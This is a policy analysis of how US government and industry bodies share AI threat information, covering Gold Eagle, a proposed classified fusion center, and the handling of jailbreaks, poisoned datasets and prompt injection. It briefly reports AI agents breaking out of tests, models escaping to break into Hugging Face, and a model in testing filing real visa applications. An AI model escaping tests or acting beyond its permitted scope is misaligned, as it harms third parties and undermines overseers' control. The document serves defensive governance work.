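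The SAFE proposal weakens the claim that existing channels are enough. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) said that companies had no widely adopted way to share AI failures in confidence, and that useful lessons often stayed inside the company that had investigated them. The Forum's agreement was sixteen months old at the time. But the proposal gives little support to DHS leadership either, because it calls for a private body, the kind of parallel group that CISA officials reportedly hoped to prevent.

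### Who is missing, and who must be told

Because the Forum has only six member companies, their researchers can get to know each other, and each company has something to lose if the others stop trusting it. A center with thousands of members could not safely circulate a collection of working jailbreaks. But the Forum leaves out other frontier developers, whose models may share the vulnerabilities its members find. The Forum has acknowledged this by planning to expand.

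The absence of infrastructure operators is harder to fix by adding members, because a water utility could do little with most of what the Forum's members exchange. The utility needs a short warning about what to switch off or check. Meserole said that the developers' channels complement the ISACs, which suggests that the Forum could pass such warnings to the sector centers. The company that supplied the information would have to let it leave the group. Someone would also have to remove the details that could help an attacker, and the water sector's center would have to turn the rest into advice. The Forum has not described such an arrangement. It could probably make one with the National Council of ISACs without a new institution, but both sides would have to pay people to run it.

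The alliance's members include more users of AI, such as financial companies, and the SAFE draft invites operators of critical infrastructure to take part. If the frontier developers joined SAFE, it would come closer than the Forum to the mixed membership that the Action Plan seems to call for. But the developers may prefer to set up their own bodies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a new organization without government oversight, although its job would be to set safety standards.

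Critics can also object that these private channels don't require companies to tell the government anything. The Forum's agreement is voluntary and covers only its members. Some jurisdictions have reporting laws, but those laws have gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face incident, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. It adds that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

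*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. After the disclosure, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

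The lack of a duty to report is a fair criticism of relying on the Forum alone, but it is a poor argument for the AI-ISAC, because companies normally join ISACs voluntarily and the Action Plan did not propose to make them report anything. Michael's process could give officials the information they want without a sharing center, but a hospital that used the affected model would still need someone to pass the warning on.

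## The case for a clearinghouse or a classified center

An ISAC circulates warnings and leaves its members to act on them, but some officials and analysts want the government to do more. The Trump administration set up a clearinghouse to check software flaws and help get them repaired, under an executive order of June 2026. Others have proposed a classified center where AI developers and intelligence agencies would exchange secrets, starting with biological and nuclear threats. Both would need staff, money and the cooperation of the same few frontier developers that an AI-ISAC would want as members.

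### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order gives the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to take part (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence abroad.

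The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks. It should coordinate software scanning so that participants don't all search the same code. It should find vulnerabilities and confirm that reported flaws are real. It should also prioritize repairs and coordinate the distribution of patches.

All of this concerns flaws in software. The clause doesn't mention jailbreaks, poisoned training data or threat indicators. It also gives no role to CAISI, which the Action Plan had paired with DHS.

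Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He also told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for new models with advanced hacking capabilities. Under it, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. A water utility chosen as a partner could then look for its own weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model.

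The Federal Register text explicitly rules out using this framework to license models. Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

### Why Mythos prompted it

The order followed two months of alarm about Mythos, though it does not name any model. Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Years of human review and automated testing had missed some of them. The model could also write working attacks, combine several flaws into one attack and help people with little expertise find flaws.

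On May 13, a bipartisan group of 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross about these findings. They noted that more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had discovered were still unpatched when it announced them. The software's makers had had little time to respond, but the figure still shows how large a backlog one model can create.

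An ISAC is poorly suited to clearing such a backlog. If a hundred companies use the same model to check the same free software library, they may send its maintainers a hundred reports of one flaw, mixed with reports of flaws that do not exist. The maintainers, who may be a few volunteers, need someone to remove the duplicates, test what is left and say which problem to fix first. Another alert would not do that. In their letter, the lawmakers expected flaws of this kind to require coordination "beyond the AI-specific approaches named in the AI Action Plan".

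The lawmakers wanted CISA to lead the work on vulnerabilities, with CAISI helping to evaluate models. Three weeks later, Trump gave the lead to the Treasury. That same week, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said, "We want CISA to be the leader in cybersecurity," according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*.

The Treasury had been involved early. The lawmakers' letter cites news reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve warned bank chief executives about Mythos in April. CISA had a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos, two sources told Axios, although Andersen joined early calls that the National Cyber Director's office led. A commentator in ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026) took the choice of the Treasury as a sign that the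 administration saw the matter mainly as an economic risk. This interpretation fits the facts, but so does the simpler explanation that CISA had lost too many people.

### Gold Eagle

The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities. A Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), described the same body as a coordination group between leading AI developers and providers of essential services.

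Only some of Gold Eagle's members are known. The government members are the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and DHS, through CISA. The announcement mentions open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies but names none. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026), and a senior White House official said that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws.

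The reports also differ on whether the open-source participants develop AI models or software. Reuters reported Cairncross as saying that the arrangement included developers of open-source AI models. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* refer to providers of open-source software. The first group would include large companies such as Meta and Nvidia, while the second includes the volunteers who maintain free code that much of the internet relies on. Gold Eagle may well involve both groups.

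From the official descriptions, a typical case would go roughly as follows. A bank uses an AI model to scan a free software library and finds a flaw. It submits a report through an intake platform that the government built with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Software checks whether anyone has already reported the flaw. Engineers from government and industry confirm the flaw is real and judge its urgency. A valid report then opens a case in CISA's existing disclosure system, where the finder and the maintainers can work on a fix in private. Once a patch is ready, the clearinghouse helps get it to the organizations that need it most.

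CyberScoop recalls that in 2021, before AI could do much of this scanning, hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool. CISA and private companies spent months finding and repairing the affected software. Many products contained Log4j without any record of it. A clearinghouse might shorten the first stage of such an emergency by confirming the flaw and concentrating on one fix, but it could not tell a hospital which of its machines contained the faulty code.

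### Results so far

On August 14, CISA and the Treasury released the Gold Eagle tool for processing reports, the main public step since the launch. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as an addition to CISA's disclosure system that screens submissions and finds duplicates. So although the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, much of the daily work appears to go through CISA. In practice, this arrangement is closer to what the House members wanted than the order suggests.

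The July announcement did not say how many flaws had been received or fixed, and no later count appears to be public. Without a count, outsiders cannot judge whether Gold Eagle has sped up repairs. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but said the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

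That may still be valuable. Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). An organization that receives 500 patches in a month and can install only 50 needs to know which 50 to install first. But Gold Eagle can only coordinate repairs, not order them, according to SC Media.

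The clearinghouse also came without its own budget. The White House said that Gold Eagle used existing authorities and resources, and the June order only told the budget office to check whether existing grants could support developers of AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities. This made the clearinghouse quick to set up, but it left repairs to whoever was already responsible for them. The commentator in ClearanceJobs recommended pairing it with funded repair programs and more support for open-source maintainers. Otherwise, AI may keep finding flaws faster than people can fix them, however well the clearinghouse sorts the reports.

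A store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target. According to The Record, administrators were still creating a system to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks at the launch, so the most sensitive part of the design was unfinished. In December, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported on a congressional hearing that followed the breach of a Treasury system. The breach has no known link to Gold Eagle, but anyone deciding whether to send the Treasury an unfixed flaw would want to know how well it protects its own computers.

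The NSA's role is a further complication because intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it against foreign targets. The government decides when to do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The House members asked whether that process needed to change now that AI was discovering so many flaws. A company might hesitate to report a flaw if it thought the government would rather exploit the flaw than fix it.

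The terms for companies were vague from the start. In July, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) listed several open questions, including how companies would join, what rules would govern them and how Gold Eagle would work with existing sharing organizations. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a lawyer warned that a bank that reported vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. After CISA released its tool, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that details about companies' protections were still limited.

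The 2015 sharing law offers some of that protection. A senior White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle depended on it and would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew it. Congress has since extended the law only to December 11, 2026.

### What the clearinghouse takes over

The Action Plan's recommendations on AI threats overlap with the clearinghouse's tasks less than the similar language might suggest.

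| What the Action Plan recommended | What the clearinghouse does about it |
|---|---|
| An AI-ISAC to share AI-security threat information across sectors | Shares software flaws and patches; news of attacks is outside its three tasks |
| DHS guidance on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Nothing in its tasks |
| Federal agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about | Probably only those in the ordinary code of an AI product |
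| Standards and playbooks for incident response that account for AI | Nothing; companies report active incidents through other channels |
| Help for AI developers in protecting their work from hackers and insiders | Indirect help, because patched systems are harder to enter |

The Action Plan did not assign anyone to coordinate scanning, validate reports or organize patches, so Gold Eagle's work mostly falls outside the plan. It overlaps with the AI-ISAC mainly in who takes part. The AI-ISAC could have been where frontier developers and infrastructure operators first worked together regularly, and the clearinghouse now has some claim to that role.

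The clearinghouse would be a sensible place to report the software flaws that OpenAI's models used to break into Hugging Face in July. But Gold Eagle's three tasks do not include telling other developers how the models escaped, or telling Hugging Face's peers what the intrusion looked like.

A stolen model, a poisoned dataset or a jailbreak would also fall outside those tasks. Existing channels can handle some of these, and Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that the government could probably duplicate some of those channels for AI threats. He was unsure how much would need to change. Phishing with AI tools might be ordinary phishing, he said, or it might be different enough to require new ways of sharing information. If his uncertainty is justified, the government has good reason to learn from the clearinghouse for a while before designing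 something larger. But it would learn mainly about software flaws, the part of the problem least like AI attacks.

### The White House task force

The task force Trump announced on October 4 is called "Super Intelligence Force". Geller reported that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who also took charge of the White House's wider AI policy that month, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whom the White House later asked to design a disclosure process for AI incidents.

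The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, which would take it to mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models.

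According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Clayton said that members had also set up three subcommittees. One coordinates with private infrastructure operators, one deals with incident reporting and response, and one deals with law enforcement. Two of these subjects are close to what an AI-ISAC would do, but a subcommittee has only a few months to work, so it can recommend a warning service but can't run one.

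On November 12 the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical operators to report AI-powered attacks. A spokesperson told Reuters that members considered ways for operators to reveal attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) connects the discussion to the year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of tests, which companies often disclosed weeks or months later.

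So far this has only been discussed. EconoTimes notes that the task force adopted no rule and created no new legal protection, and that the Reuters report did not identify an AI-powered attack on any of the sectors it named.

The task force will also have to decide what counts as an AI-powered attack. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network can see which machines the intruder reached, but often can't tell whether a person or an AI model directed the attack. If a rule relied on hospitals alone to identify AI-powered attacks, they would often have to guess. It would be better to collect reports of all serious attacks and compare them with AI developers' records, as an AI-ISAC could.

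CISA is the agency with the most experience of such work, but it has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The criticism is fair, since one of the subcommittees was set up to work with those operators. CISA may be contributing out of public view, and it is unclear whether the White House excluded it deliberately. But the chair is an intelligence chief and a vice chair is a Pentagon official, and both are more used to handling secrets than to advising operators such as water utilities.

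### A center for secrets

Other proposals would make secrecy the main purpose. Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) calls for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where frontier developers and the intelligence agencies would share classified information in both directions. Hersman, a GovAI researcher, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. She published the proposal on July 15, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, and argued that security measures designed to stop hacking would not deal with the next dangerous ability AI models acquired.

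Hersman expects that ability to be biological. In one 2025 test, leading models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. She acknowledges that the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon, so it offers little evidence of how close a real attack is. Her argument depends more on the difference between cyber and biological threats. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have long exchanged unclassified evidence about them, but biological attacks are rare, and much of what the government knows about people who want to carry one out is secret.

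Suppose a model's user asks a series of questions about one unusual pathogen. The developer can see the questions but can't tell whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. An intelligence agency may know that a certain group has been trying to obtain the same pathogen, but it can't see the questions. Anyone trying to recognize the danger would need both pieces of information. An ordinary ISAC couldn't combine them, because doing so would require classified computers, secure rooms and staff with high-level security clearances.

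In Hersman's design, companies would report suspicious patterns of behavior, dangerous requests and the model's answers, what their models can do, and signs of foreign targeting. They would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The agencies would tell companies how hostile groups actually try to acquire weapons, so that developers could build safeguards against those methods. The center would also test models against classified information and prepare for crises. It would address biological risks first, then others such as chemical and nuclear weapons.

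She wants a firewall to keep the government from using the shared information for punitive regulatory or law enforcement action. Companies that acted in good faith would also get some protection from liability. The center would stay out of domestic policing and foreign intelligence collection, and companies would share in governing it. She suggests modeling the legal safeguards on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies.

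The firewall needs a more precise definition than Hersman gives it. Developers have good reason to want protection. In June the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline for more than two weeks, and no company would volunteer a weakness if it could lead to that. But if the firewall also kept evidence about a dangerous user from the police, the center could detect a plot and be unable to stop it. Hersman wants the government to respond quickly to misuse, so she presumably means the firewall to protect only the companies. The rules would have to specify this, and a court might still ask for the evidence.

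Export control laws restrict information that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that discovers its model can give such help may risk penalties if it sends the details to the wrong person, so the safest legal course may be to tell nobody. A formal center with a list of approved recipients could reduce this risk, though Hersman accepts that Congress may have to change the export rules. Competing companies could also send anonymized data to the center instead of to each other, which would lessen antitrust concerns.

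### The June memorandum and the "federal fusion point"

Hersman saw an opportunity in a national security memorandum that Trump issued on June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order. By her account, it directs national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, secure AI systems and defend against threats that AI makes possible. It also gives agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies for sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, vetting staff and protecting data centers.

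The memorandum doesn't call for a fusion center. Hersman thinks agencies could have included one in their response, but she criticizes the memorandum for concentrating on cyber threats and treating partnerships as separate arrangements instead of creating a permanent body. If the 120 days ran from the memorandum's date, they ended in early October. There is no known announcement of such a center.

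She also cites a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two of whose researchers had welcomed the AI-ISAC in 2025. The playbook proposes "designating" a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". This seems to mean a single government office, perhaps an existing one, that would collect what agencies and companies know about AI risks.

Such an office would address the complaint, made more serious by the events of 2026, that developers have no single place to report worrying news. A developer could now plausibly call CISA, CAISI, the Treasury or the task force, and each might receive only part of the information. A single office that collected and combined these reports would make it clear whom to call. It would do less for companies that want information in return, unless it could also share secrets with them.

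House members from both parties have supported part of the idea. In their May letter, they asked the National Cyber Director for a secure way for companies and evaluators to exchange sensitive results, including classified ones about biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but they did not ask for a new center.

### Cost, speed and clearances

A fusion point would probably be the cheaper of the two, since designating an office mainly takes a decision and some extra staff. Hersman's center would need secure facilities, classified computing power for testing models, and people who understand both weapons and AI. She doesn't estimate the cost but proposes that companies and the government share it, with experts on temporary assignments and company employees on loan. This would help with salaries, because AI companies pay far more than agencies do, but the government would still have to buy and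 run the secure computers. Developers' employees could also learn about competitors, so the center would need strict rules on what information they could take back to their companies.

The clearinghouse opened six weeks after Trump's order, partly because it could build on CISA's existing system. A classified center would have less to build on and would find that speed hard to match. Hersman says there is no time for lengthy reviews and recommends practice exercises and temporary solutions. But she also says nondisclosure agreements, security rules and antitrust arrangements must be in place before the center operates. Six companies took about a year to settle the terms of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, and they did not need the intelligence agencies to agree. Starting with biology alone, as Hersman suggests, would shorten these preparations, but they would still take time.

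Designating a fusion point could be faster if the White House itself chose the office, because leaving the choice to the agencies would probably start the kind of turf war that Hayden predicted over AI security. The office would also need staff to analyze what people told it.

The shortage of cleared people is harder to solve, and money would help only a little. Clearing private staff is slow. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens, while frontier developers also employ people from other countries. She proposes a core of cleared experts, with others getting one-time access to a particular secret when they need it. She also cites the Institute's idea of a "National AI Reserve Corps" of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call on in a crisis.

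An expert with a security clearance can make only limited use of classified information when colleagues lack clearances. Suppose the expert learns at the center that a hostile group is interested in a certain toxin. The engineers who train the model's safeguards may not be cleared, so the expert has to get them to block the right questions without explaining why. They might block too little, or so much that the model becomes useless to honest researchers. Hersman proposes "tear line" reports, in which agencies put a less classified version below a line so that recipients can pass it on. The center would be useful to most of a developer's staff only if agencies wrote these versions quickly and included enough detail to act on.

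A classified center would do even less for the infrastructure operators in the Action Plan, because a small water utility, for example, is unlikely to employ anyone with a clearance. Hersman recognizes this limit, and wants the center to fill a gap rather than centralize everything. She calls close coordination with the ISACs essential. A warning that was originally classified would have to reach the utility through an unclassified channel, which an AI-ISAC or the water sector's own center could provide.

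## Whether the center should handle model vulnerabilities as well as intrusions

A warning helps a water utility only if the utility can act on it. Other organizations can usually act on news of an intrusion by blocking the attacker's server or searching their logs for its address. News of a model vulnerability often helps only the model's developer. The White House's Action Plan does not specify which kind of news the AI-ISAC should share, and the existing centers have far more experience with intrusions.

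### How the reports differ

The traces of an intrusion, such as the address of an attacker's server, are short and exact, and defenders can use them without knowing anything about the victim. Because attackers switch servers, a rough warning within hours is usually better than a complete one a week later. If the warning leaks, the attacker learns that somebody has noticed, but this rarely does serious harm because the address is of little use to other criminals.

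A jailbreak is harder to confirm because the same model may refuse a request many times and then grant it. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that problems in machine learning models, unlike ordinary software bugs, have to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Suppose a jailbreak works on one try in twenty and the tries are independent. A developer who tests it ten times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and needs 59 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If the person who reports the jailbreak doesn't say how often it worked, a careful engineer may conclude that the report is false.

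Repairs are also a matter of degree. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a filter against one jailbreak of its model Fable 5. The filter blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. A software patch can have side effects too, but it normally removes the vulnerability. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

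One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models could plausibly share the weakness. But circulating a full jailbreak report widely is dangerous because it contains the attack, and anyone who reads it can try it. Without a complete fix, publishing the report may never be safe.

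NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* objects to treating all of this as the developer's problem. It compares a manipulated model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for letting the query through. On this view, a bank or hospital can do a good deal about a jailbreak without waiting for the developer, by restricting who can use the model, what it can access and which answers get out. The argument is convincing when the model is one part of a larger product, but less so when the answer itself is the danger, as when a user persuades a public chatbot to help attack someone else.

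| | Intrusion | Model vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Machine-readable indicators and a short note | Examples, exact model version, how the finder reached it, number of tries and successes |
| Speed | To everyone within hours | To developers at once, to others when they have a step to take |
| Audience | As many defenders as possible | Developers of affected models, then companies that build on them |
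| Secrecy | Conceal the victim and spread the indicator | Conceal the technique, sometimes for good |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

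### Three reports in one morning

Suppose an AI-ISAC exists and receives three reports on the same day.

If an intruder uses an engineer's stolen login to reach the server holding a frontier developer's unreleased model weights, other developers need to know quickly, since a group that wants one company's weights probably wants theirs. The cloud provider and the company that runs the login system need to know too. They can all block the intruder's addresses, search their logs for similar visits and cancel any exposed passwords. IT-ISAC could circulate the indicators of the intrusion if the developer belonged to it, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers unauthorized access to models. The AI-ISAC would mainly help by reaching developers that belong to neither.

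If the intruder copied the weights, more organizations have reason to know about the theft, because nobody can recall the copy and the thief may be able to remove its safeguards. A pipeline operator would want to know that a hostile group now has a model that is good at finding weaknesses in industrial software, though it has no use for the details of the stolen login. The energy sector's center could deliver that warning, which is closer to an intelligence assessment than to an indicator of compromise.

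The next report comes from a university researcher who has found a way to word requests so that models from four companies help with hacking. The developers can reproduce the problem, train filters and look for accounts that already use the wording. If one of the models is available for download, its developer can improve the next version but can't change the copies people already have. In the meantime, companies that build products on any of the four models can limit what the model can do. A hospital may need a single instruction, such as to stop its AI assistant from acting on incoming email until further notice, but it doesn't need the wording.

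Several bodies could accept a report of the jailbreak, but none would get it to everyone who needs it. Each developer has its own reporting channel, and a Forum member that received the report could share it with the other five. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps when a flaw affects several suppliers, accepts reports about any system. For now, the researcher would probably have to notify all four companies separately, because recipients don't pass reports on by default. If the jailbreak got models to help with a dangerous pathogen instead of hacking, the developers might also want the intelligence agencies' view, which Hersman's classified center is meant to provide.

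The last report concerns a public dataset in which someone has planted examples that make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The site that hosts the dataset can take it down, and anyone who has downloaded it can check the file's hash. The hash works like a threat indicator and should go to everybody. But deleting the file does not fix a model already trained on it. Developers have to find out which of their models used the data, test them, and perhaps retrain them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* notes that attacks on models can remain hidden for long periods. The company sells security products, but the point is sound for a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers.

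Secrecy is also harder here than in the other two cases. The center can't write privately to everyone affected, because it doesn't know who downloaded the data. If it publishes the phrase, it tells attackers how to control models still in use. The center should publish the hash and give the phrase only to people who need it for testing. The Forum's agreement covers poisoned data among its six members, and the CERT Coordination Center could contact known users, but no existing body clearly has the job of finding the small companies, laboratories and hospitals that trained something on the file. A center that spans many sectors would add more here than in the other two cases.

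### One checklist for both

CISA has already tried a single procedure for incidents and vulnerabilities. In its January 2025 AI playbook, it explains how companies can voluntarily report either kind of problem in an AI system and what the agency may do with the information. It uses the usual computer security definition of an incident, which is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems that depend on it, or of the information they hold. CISA asks companies to describe the problem, how they noticed it, the AI systems involved, the users affected and any suspected attacker, and to provide technical evidence such as threat indicators.

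The developer with the stolen login could answer nearly all of this, but the researcher with the jailbreak would have to leave much of it blank because there is no intruder, victim or malicious address to report. The definition also fits the jailbreak poorly, since nobody has read secret files, altered data or shut down a service when a chatbot gives a stranger dangerous advice.

Reporting forms are similarly divided. The CISA form that Longpre and colleagues examined is for security incidents. It has 28 to 45 fields, 18 to 20 of them compulsory, and does not allow anonymous reports. The CERT Coordination Center's form is for vulnerabilities, has 13 compulsory fields and allows anonymity. OpenAI's form for security researchers has seven fields, four of them compulsory. Longer forms help the recipient sort reports but discourage people from submitting them. An AI-ISAC that used CISA's form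 for everything would probably receive fewer jailbreaks from independent researchers, who are often the first to find them.

### Numbers and disclosure for AI flaws

Coordinated disclosure is the established way to handle flaws in ordinary software. A researcher tells the supplier about a flaw in private, the supplier prepares a fix, and both then publish. The flaw gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which MITRE maintains with CISA's backing, so that a hospital, a software company and a security vendor can be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

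The routine works for AI products when the weakness is in the surrounding software. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, carries a record of a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. In prompt injection, a model treats hostile text as instructions. The record lists the affected versions, so a customer can tell whether to upgrade. OpenAI can assign numbers to such flaws in its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers security problems that outsiders report and that could compromise its systems, the software it distributes or data.

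Weaknesses in the models themselves mostly do not get CVE numbers. The CVE Program published guidance on AI-related flaws in February 2025, and a working group later drafted a playbook on when such flaws should get numbers. According to CVE Board minutes, the group thought most problems arise in applications of AI rather than in models. NVIDIA goes further and argues that giving a jailbreak a number would only restate that models are open to a known type of attack. It accepts one possible exception, a deliberately poisoned model, because the corrupted weights are in a particular file that users can identify and replace.

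NVIDIA makes AI chips and software, so the rule it favors would also spare developers a public list of their models' failures. Still, the argument about numbers is largely right. A number is most useful when it leads to an upgrade, and no upgrade is certain to stop a jailbreak. A center could use a simpler internal label, so that developers knew when they were testing the same jailbreak, without publishing a record of it. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analyzed records from 2021 to 2025 because it was still unclear whether the CVE program was ready to capture AI-related vulnerabilities adequately.

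The program has little capacity for experiments in any case. AI tools now find so many flaws in ordinary software that new records are forecast to reach 70,135 in 2026, up 45.6 percent from 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Katie Noble of Intel, a member of the program's board, warned that the program would be "left in the dust" at its current pace and with its current tools, according to SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program*. More than 700 people registered for a forum the program held in July. The notes from CVE Program (2026) describe duplicates, false positives and flaws in abandoned projects that nobody clearly owns, but they record no consensus on how far to change the system.

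The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which frontier developers could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. They would need reproducible evidence and human checks, and would have to notify the supplier before publishing flaws of medium or high severity. The trial will add to what developers tell software makers, but it has no equivalent for what developers learn about each other's models.

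Researchers have proposed ways to fill that gap. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centers that would send reports to subscribers by subject. Meta might subscribe to reports about one of its own models, and a government agency to all reports about cybersecurity. In the FLARE-AI system, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, researchers choose which developers, coordinators and databases receive their reports, using a single form with as few as six required fields. Several organizations have committed to accept reports through it, and a demonstration version is online. There is no evidence yet on whether it leads to faster fixes.

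By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of what passes through it, so it creates no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. An AI-ISAC could treat jailbreaks the same way, but without an archive, its analysts couldn't notice that a new jailbreak resembles one from last year.

The survey's finding that developers rarely share reports with competitors is compatible with the Forum's statement that its members exchange jailbreaks. The Forum's exchange is confidential, so a study of public reporting forms would be unlikely to pick it up, and members may be more willing to share what their own staff find than what outsiders send them.

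### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the government to restrict two commercial models that Anthropic had released on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. On June 12 the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

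In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that someone had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and said that many less capable ones, including competitors' models, found the same flaws.

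Officials explained less in public. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that over two weeks the department had worked to keep the country's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had added its new filter. The company said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

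Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, so the two companies had a private channel. Public accounts don't show whether Amazon used it. The companies and the government had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, because jailbreaks had no common severity scoring system like the one for software flaws.

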